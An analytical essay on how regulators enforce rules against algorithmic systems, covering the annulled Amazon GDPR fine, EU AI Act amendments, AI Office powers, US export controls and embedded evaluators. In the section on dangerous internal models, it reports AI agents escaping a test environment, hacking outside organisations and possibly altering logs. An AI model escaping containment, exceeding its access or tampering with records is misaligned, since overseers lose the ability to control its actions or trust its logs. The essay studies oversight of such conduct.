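Until March 2026, the second-largest GDPR fine was the one Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, imposed on Amazon. After a complaint in France, the CNPD opened an investigation in 2019 into how Amazon used customers' data to choose adverts for them. On 15 July 2021 it fined the company €746 million and ordered it to comply, with a penalty of €746,000 for each day of delay.

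Amazon appealed that October and lost at first instance on 18 March 2025. The fine and the order nevertheless remained suspended while it could still appeal. On 12 March 2026 the Administrative Court, the higher of the two courts, annulled the decision. The Luxembourg magazine Paperjam (2026) sets out its two reasons:

1. The CNPD had not examined whether Amazon had broken the law intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice had made this a condition of any GDPR fine in two judgments of 5 December 2023, more than two years after the CNPD's decision.
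2. The CNPD had imposed a fine almost automatically once it found breaches, without considering whether another measure would have suited the case better.

The court still agreed that Amazon could not rely on its "legitimate interest" in advertising to process the data, and that the company had breached its duties on transparency and on people's rights to see and correct their data and object to its use. It sent the case back to the CNPD, which may impose a new fine if it does the missing analysis. The law firm CMS listed the case as still open with the CNPD in May 2026. *ETid 778*, the case's entry in the fines database GDPR Enforcement Tracker, now shows the fine as €0.

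The first reason is somewhat unfair to the CNPD, which could not have followed judgments that did not exist yet. The second is fairer, since the GDPR had always let authorities choose between measures. Proving negligence should also be possible, because under the 2023 judgments a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was wrong, even if it did not know which rule it was breaking. Amazon argues that the law was ambiguous in 2018, that nobody had given it clear guidance and that it acted in good faith. These arguments may reduce a new fine considerably.

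By the hearing in January 2026, Amazon had stopped relying on legitimate interest and was asking users for consent, so the order was no longer needed. CNPD (2026) attributes the change to the regulator's own action. The regulator deserves some of the credit, but the EU's Court of Justice had ruled against Meta on the same legal question in July 2023, which would have given Amazon reason enough to change course.

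The requirement of fault could matter a great deal in cases about algorithms, because companies often don't know what their models do. In the Foodinho case, the Garante treated that ignorance as serious negligence. Authorities that want their fines upheld will have to argue explicitly that such ignorance is negligent, and show what checks a careful company would have carried out.

Courts have annulled, at least temporarily, five of the decisions described in this and earlier sections: the Austrian ban on the job centre score, the first Foodinho fine, the British measures against Clearview, the ChatGPT fine and the Amazon fine. Only the Austrian court thought the authority had been wrong about the system itself. The other four objected to the authority's jurisdiction, the size of the fine or the reasons for it. Higher courts later reversed three of the five annulments, the Austrian one only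 in part. So authorities have mostly judged the systems well but made procedural mistakes, which more and better-paid lawyers could prevent.

### From first complaint to last ruling

The table measures each main case from the earliest datable trigger to the latest ruling or settlement.

| Case | Trigger | Latest ruling or settlement | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMIN, France | Ministry asks for an opinion, August 1980 | Unfavourable opinion, June 1981 | 10 months |
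| St George's, Britain | Two doctors write to the equality body, December 1986 | Findings, February 1988 | 1 year 2 months |
| Uber Eats, Britain | Courier's claim, October 2021 | Settlement, March 2024 | 2 years 5 months |
| Svea, Finland (tribunal) | Refusal of credit, July 2015 | Prohibition, March 2018 | 2 years 8 months |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data breach, March 2023 | Fine annulled, March 2026 | 3 years |
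| Facebook housing adverts, US | Government charge, March 2019 | Settlement, June 2022 | 3 years 3 months |
| Job centre score, Austria | Ban, August 2020 | Sent back to lower court, December 2023 | 3 years 4 months |
| Clearview, Britain | Fine and order, May 2022 | Upper Tribunal, October 2025 | 3 years 5 months |
| Trivago, Australia | Lawsuit, August 2018 | Penalty, April 2022 | 3 years 8 months |
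| Childcare benefit, Netherlands | Tip, April 2017 | First fine, November 2021 | 4 years 7 months |
| Foodinho, Italy | Inspection, July 2019 | Second fine, November 2024 | 5 years 4 months |
| Amazon, Luxembourg | Investigation, 2019 | Fine annulled, March 2026 | About 7 years |
| Google location data, Ireland | Complaints, 2018 | Fine, September 2026 | About 8 years |

The median is 3 years and 4 months. The true figure is longer, because several rows start with an authority's own charge or order, which came after months of investigation, and because the latest ruling in the Austrian, Clearview, Amazon and Google cases did not end the dispute. In the two quickest cases, both from the 1980s, the accused institutions were a ministry and a medical school, and they gave way without going to court.

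A developer that replaces its model every six months would go through six or seven versions in the median time. OpenAI removed the original ChatGPT model from the service in July 2024, four months before the Garante fined the company over the launch. An expert who wants to test a replaced system may find that the company no longer has it, and the company can truthfully answer any finding by saying it has since changed the software.

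Orders last longer when they are not tied to a particular model. An order to remove one input from one model is out of date as soon as the next model arrives. Luxembourg's order to Amazon concerned the legal basis for using people's data, so it would have applied to any algorithm Amazon built on that data. The Garante's instruction that Foodinho repeat its bias check after changing how it used customer feedback also remains useful when the algorithm changes.

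The fastest tool is an emergency order like the Garante's against ChatGPT, but it requires a defect that anyone can see. Bias in a model is rarely visible from outside, so the authority first has to secure the evidence. It could begin every inquiry by ordering the company to keep a working copy of each version, with its training records and test results, until the last appeal is decided. Storing this material would cost little compared with reconstructing it five years later.

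Organisations sometimes change their conduct long before a ruling. The Dutch tax administration dropped nationality from its risk model three years before it was fined, and Google changed how it handled user data before the DPC announced its decision. The slow procedure therefore did some good for the people affected at the time. But other organisations learn the rule only when the decision is published, and by then they may have copied the practice.

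### When the government withdraws the mandate

Even the slow authorities in Europe have kept their legal powers, whereas the US federal government has told its agencies to stop using one of theirs.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, won its first settlement over automated hiring in August 2023. The case concerned iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC, the company's application software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, including more than 200 qualified people. One applicant exposed this by applying twice with identical details except for the date of birth, and got an interview only as the younger candidate. iTutorGroup agreed to pay the rejected applicants $365,000, about $1,800 each.

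The software used age itself, so this was a case of direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment. The government still pursues such cases, but on 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing the rules on disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, and to review their pending cases. According to the order, the doctrine pushes employers to balance their workforce by race to avoid lawsuits, and so leads to the unequal treatment that the law forbids.

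Employers have some incentive to hire by quota if any gap between groups exposes them to a claim, but the law already lets them defend a rule that the job requires. The doctrine also matters far more for software than for human recruiters. Few developers would write a rule against women over 55, but a model trained on past hiring can reach much the same result through graduation years and gaps in a CV. Because nobody chose that result, a claimant who has to prove intent will usually fail.

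The agencies followed the order. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close their pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of the month. The workers could still sue on their own, but that is of little use to someone like Anna in the insurance example, who had no figures of her own. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees lenders, proposed removing disparate impact from its rule on credit discrimination. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

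Private lawsuits over disparate impact continue because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let a lawsuit against the software company Workday proceed as a collective action, which other rejected applicants could join. The suit claims that Workday's screening tools disadvantaged applicants over 40. The plaintiffs have to pay for their own experts or find lawyers willing to wait for a share of the winnings.

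Some states have taken over part of the work. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, which her office alleged had not tested its automated lending model for disparate impact. The model used the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who fail to repay their federal loans. Two applicants with the same income and credit record could get different scores because their colleges had different default rates, and Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to have attended colleges with higher rates. Finland's tribunal had objected to Svea's model for a similar reason. The settlement also required Earnest to set up a system for testing its models and correcting unfair results.

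California's rules on automated hiring tools took effect in October 2025, and New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact that December. A national company may decide that one tested model is cheaper than fifty versions, which would also benefit people in other states. It can also use the tested model only for applicants from the strict states, and the Massachusetts attorney general has no power to object to how the company treats applicants in Texas.

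## New AI laws and the limits of the older bodies, 2024–2026

While American federal agencies were dropping their cases on indirect discrimination, the EU was adding to the powers of its older bodies. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. These include hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and the monitoring of students in exams, and the list covers most of the uses in the older cases. But Xenidis notes that some automated systems lack the autonomy and adaptability to count as AI and can still discriminate. A points table like Svea's might fall outside the Act, and only the older laws would apply to it.

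### Documents, tests and dates

*Article 77* of the AI Act lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, request any information or documentation that exists under the Act if they need it for their work. Under the 2024 text, they could ask the company directly. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, these requests go through the market surveillance authority, the national office that checks whether AI systems comply. That office must get the material from the company if it doesn't already have it.

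Going through the market surveillance authority will take extra time, but the preamble to the amendment states that the bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws. The Garante can therefore still send inspectors to a company like Foodinho without asking another authority. Equality bodies with weak investigative powers stand to benefit more from Article 77, so delays by the market surveillance authority would also hurt them more.

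If the documents aren't enough to establish whether a company has broken the law, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system. The authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve the body closely. With this power, the Dutch Institute could have asked for a test of the exam software on volunteers, which could have changed Robin Pocornie's case against VU Amsterdam.

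For now there is little to request, because the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products such as medical devices are due to apply from 2 August 2028. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) describes the political deal of May 2026 behind these dates as an admission that the original Act was causing companies serious problems. The technical standards and the national authorities were also late.

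A high-risk system already on the market before its deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An employer that buys screening software in November 2027 could use the same version for years, and an equality body would have no documentation under the Act to request.

An equality body also has to know that a system exists. Xenidis writes that there is no clear and consistent information on how public administrations use automated systems. The Act's EU database of high-risk systems should help. DLA Piper reports that negotiators kept the duty to register systems there, which earlier talks had put in doubt. A provider that considers its hiring tool harmless enough to fall outside the high-risk rules must still register it, but no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons.

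The most useful change for proving discrimination may be a new article on sensitive data. Breeze, the dating app, had no clear legal way to record its users' ethnicity. The amended Act lets providers and users of any AI system process such data if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. Breeze could now check whether its algorithm puts dark-skinned users at a disadvantage. But the article creates no duty to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category, so companies using those systems can choose not to check.

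### The equality body directives

Two EU directives of 2024 address funding and legal staff for equality bodies, which the AI Act doesn't provide. Directive 2024/1499 covers discrimination based on race, religion, age, disability and sexual orientation, as well as sex discrimination in social security and in access to goods and services. Directive 2024/1500 covers sex discrimination at work. Member states had until June 2026 to implement both.

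The directives require governments to give equality bodies the staff, premises and technical means they need, and the preamble to Directive 2024/1499 mentions the ability to assess automated systems. Every equality body must be able to submit observations to a court and must have at least one of three other powers: to sue on behalf of victims, to join their lawsuits, or to sue in its own name. Governments can choose not to grant the third power, which would matter most for algorithms because it would let the Dutch Institute take Meta to court over its job adverts without first finding a woman who could prove that she had missed one.

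Neither directive sets a minimum budget, so a finance ministry can always claim that the current budget is enough. Both also leave binding decisions optional, so they do not fix the main weakness of the Dutch and French rulings against Meta, which is that they were not binding.

### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

The change to the AI Act was part of a larger package that the European Commission published on 19 November 2025 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The package also contains the rewrite of Article 22.

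The Commission proposed replacing the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions in Article 22 with a list of the situations in which an organisation may make them. The proposal would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The people affected would keep their right to human review.

The second change is the important one. The European authorities' guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need a machine to sift them. An employer with 30 applications can hardly say that, because someone could read them in an afternoon, but the Commission's wording would let it leave the decision to a machine anyway. That wording may not survive the negotiations.

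Britain has already gone further. A 2025 reform lets organisations make most such decisions by machine if they offer safeguards, but keeps the strict rule for sensitive data.

### Who supervises the most powerful models

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The 2026 amendment also gave the office exclusive control over two groups of AI systems, which produces this division of work:

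| What someone wants to complain about | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model itself | AI Office |
| A chatbot built on its developer's own model | AI Office |
| AI built into a very large platform, such as Facebook | AI Office |
| A hiring tool that another company built on a bought-in model | National market surveillance authority |
| The employer that uses the tool | National market surveillance authority |

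There are exceptions, including for the police, the courts and AI in regulated products. Equality bodies and data protection authorities can still apply their own laws in every row.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to use its full powers over general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office can demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require the developer to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, compared with 4% under the GDPR. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce its risks themselves.

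Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the AI Office can ask for the source code, the weights and everything that the developer's own employees can see. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market after a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act, before it opens formal proceedings.

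The AI Office can order a company to keep the data and documents needed to investigate AI systems the Office supervises, which would help when a model disappears before a case ends. It can also make a company's promises binding, and must then publish the decision and name the company. The daily penalty for failing to comply can reach 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €5 million a day, fifty times the daily penalty the CNIL set for Clearview.

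In practice the AI Office starts with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", which it describes as its first tool of choice. This resembles the Irish Data Protection Commission's supervision, and in both cases it is difficult for outsiders to find out what a company agreed to. The office also uses its formal powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

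### Does the old record predict the new one?

A pessimist about these new powers could argue as follows:

1. The older bodies had strong powers on paper. Data protection authorities could inspect companies, stop systems and impose large fines.
2. They still found out about harmful systems late, usually from a victim, an insider or a journalist.
3. Once they knew, they needed years to get proof and defend their decision in court.
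4. Companies that refused to cooperate, such as Clearview, often suffered little.
5. Developers of advanced AI know far more about their systems than any regulator does, replace them every few months, and have more money for lawyers.
6. So regulators of advanced AI will also act late and slowly, and determined companies will be able to resist them.

The claim about late discovery has the best support. The open door at St George's and the tip about the Dutch childcare benefit model are good examples. The claim about slowness is also well founded. The main cases took a median of over three years, although the Garante stopped ChatGPT within days.

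The claim that companies can resist is weak. Most developers of advanced AI want European customers, as OpenAI did and Clearview did not, so the threat of losing the European market should persuade them to comply. The record also overrepresents conflict, because it leaves out companies that quietly fix their software after a phone call from an authority.

Defenders of the new regulators also argue that the AI Office can see documents before a release. Such a review produced the quickest result in the record, in the GAMIN case. But the CNIL's opinion was hard to override, whereas a developer under the AI Act doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model. The office has to notice the problem in the developer's own risk assessment and then decide to intervene. Early access has also been hard to get. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that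 the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. The AI Office could not compel access then, but it can now.

The AI Office has far more specialists than a data protection authority with two IT experts. Pisonero Hernández reports for the news agency Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. If ten companies each released four important models or upgrades a year, each release would get one person's work for a year, with nobody left to handle incidents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which considers the planned staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

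The best reply is that regulators have few companies to watch. Perhaps a dozen developers train the most advanced models, while the CNIL already had to deal with thousands of declarations a year in 1981. A regulator can get to know a dozen companies well. But this helps only with problems in the models themselves, and most harm to job applicants or borrowers will come from the thousands of businesses that build on those models.

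### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a logistics company hires warehouse managers using an AI agent that a small software firm built on another company's model. The agent reads each application, looks the applicant up online, asks them questions by chat, and rejects nine in ten applicants without telling a recruiter.

Few rejected applicants would complain, because they cannot see how the agent treated others. A trade union or a researcher could submit pairs of invented applications that differ in one fact, as an applicant did with iTutorGroup. An equality body could also open its own inquiry and ask for the pass rates of men and women.

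Proving discrimination would take more work than at St George's, because an agent may answer the same application differently on different days. If it accepts a man's application in 60 of 100 attempts and an otherwise identical woman's application in 50, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The same percentages over 1,000 attempts each would practically rule out chance. Running the agent 2,000 times would cost little, but only the employer, its supplier or an authority with access to the agent can do so without flooding the company with fake applications.

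Unlike a points table, the agent may also give written reasons for its decisions. An investigator should treat these as a lead, because a written explanation can leave out what decided the case. If the agent's notes cite "uninterrupted commitment" as a strength, the investigator can next test pairs of cases that differ only in whether there is a career break.

A useful order would bar the employer from rejecting applicants without human review until it had passed a test covering specified groups, and would require it to repeat the test after every update. The new rule on sensitive data would allow the employer to run the test itself. Deleting the model would harm thousands of other customers and leave in place the agent's instructions, which are a more likely source of the problem.

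The older record is a good guide here because the harm is familiar, the equality body has a law that covers it, and the burden of proof would shift to the employer. The AI Act would add access to documents and a test of the system, but only for systems that come under it from December 2027.

### A chatbot that harms a minor

Suppose a 14-year-old talks to a general-purpose chatbot for hours every night, and it encourages her to starve herself. Her parents find the conversations only after she is in hospital.

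They would certainly complain, and they would hold most of the evidence, because the chats are on her phone. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, relying largely on the conversations they found after his death. It would be harder to establish whether the chatbot caused the harm or accompanied an illness that had other causes. To decide that, and to find out what the company knew, a court or authority would need internal test results and earlier complaints.

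A data protection authority could object to a chatbot's missing age check, as the Garante did with Replika. A consumer agency could pursue a company that advertised its chatbot as safe for teenagers. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots. In the EU, the AI Office would supervise a chatbot if its developer also made the model. The AI Act bans systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities in a way likely to cause significant harm. Anyone, including parents, can use the office's complaint tool to report the provider of a system the office supervises, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

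Acting quickly matters more than the size of a fine because other children are still using the same chatbot. An emergency order could restrict minors' access until the company had fixed the problem. An age check alone would be a poor remedy, as it was with ChatGPT in Italy. The authority should also require the company to test long conversations in which the user writes like a teenager, since a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request at first may comply after three hours. Only a court could award the family compensation.

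This case looks more like the ChatGPT ban than like Foodinho. Anyone can see the defect, the company wants access to the market, and the authority can act before it understands the model. The pessimist's argument about slow proof is therefore weaker here, although the first child is still harmed before anyone acts.

### A dangerous model inside its developer's company

The third case has already happened in part. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Dutch childcare benefit case shows why the AI Office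 was right to request more than the companies chose to send.

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies. Its text, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the companies can argue that their work fell within this exemption. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is doubtful whether the agents' escape into the real world counts as such a test, because the developers had meant to keep them in a closed environment.

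A company could also use a model for months to write its code without ever selling the model. For AI systems, the Act counts a company's own use as "putting into service" only if that use takes place in the EU. The duties for general-purpose models depend mainly on placing the model on the EU market. A model used only by its developer in San Francisco could fall outside both rules.

The older bodies would have even fewer grounds to act, because no applicant has suffered discrimination and no customer has received a false promise. A data protection authority could step in if the agent had copied personal data from the organisations it entered, because those organisations would have to report the breach. But its case would be about the stolen data, and it could do little about the agent.

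If the agent stayed inside the company's own systems, outsiders wouldn't know to complain. The only proof would be the company's logs, which the agent might have been able to alter. Any report would therefore have to come from staff, and the AI Office has a secure tool for whistleblowers. The European Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models that escape control (European Commission). A useful order would make the company preserve its logs, suspend the model's access to its own systems, and let outsiders check the repairs. The AI Office's emergency power to keep a model off the market doesn't fit, since nobody is trying to sell it.

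The pessimist's argument is strongest here, but this is also where the small number of companies matters most. An authority cannot wait for complaints, but it could place its own staff in a dozen companies.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government showed in June 2026 how fast a state can act against a developer on its own territory. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for something other companies may do freely. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access the company's Mythos and Fable models.

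Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

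No older body has acted as quickly and as widely as the Commerce Department, whose letter removed two models worldwide. The department did not have to prove harm, publish a finding or wait for an appeal. The Garante's order against ChatGPT was almost as fast but took effect only in Italy.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not disclosed its export controls order. An official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this use of export law as unprecedented and questions whether the government can dictate who uses an AI system. The controls ended after 18 days, so Anthropic had little reason to take that question to court.

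Developers could learn little from the episode about what they must do. The Garante published its conditions for ChatGPT's return, so other companies could read them. Here a single department decided in private, and the government then asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, as DW reports. A government that can withdraw a model for security reasons can use the same letter to punish a company it dislikes. The law also targets foreigners' access, so it might not cover a dangerous model that only Americans used inside an American company.

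### Evaluators inside the companies

The opposite approach relies on companies' consent. Anthropic (2026), in *An update on independent evaluators*, announced on 15 October that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the bank examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI (2026), in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

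These evaluators could help most with the internal model, where there is nobody to complain, because they can examine it while it is in use and talk to the engineers. Their published work is also more critical than one might expect from people invited in by the company. In October METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning their pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and found the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

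METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. If it found a dangerous model, it could warn the company and, subject to redactions, the public. Anthropic decides which evaluators to admit and on what terms, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Bank examiners don't have that problem, because banks can't refuse to be examined.

| | Speed | Legal force | Independence |
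|---|---|---|---|
| Older bodies | Usually years; days or weeks in an emergency | Binding from data protection authorities, often only advice from equality bodies | Separate from government and companies; courts can overturn their decisions |
| US export controls | Same day | Binding | A government department acts alone and gives no public reasons |
| Outside evaluators | Can find problems before release | None beyond the agreement | They publish their own findings, but the company sets the terms |
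| EU AI Office | First formal requests within three weeks of gaining its powers | Binding, up to withdrawal of a model | Part of the European Commission; the Court of Justice can review its decisions |

The AI Office is less independent than a data protection authority, which no minister may instruct. It belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and wants European companies to adopt AI. A commissioner could be reluctant to withdraw an American model from the market during a trade dispute.

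The office can appoint independent experts to examine a model on its behalf, so it could combine its legal powers with the evaluators' knowledge. But it has to take into account any contracts an expert has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the independence of the people who know these companies' models best may be the easiest to challenge. The Commission could avoid this by paying the experts itself and using its own power of access, so that they wouldn't need a developer's permission.
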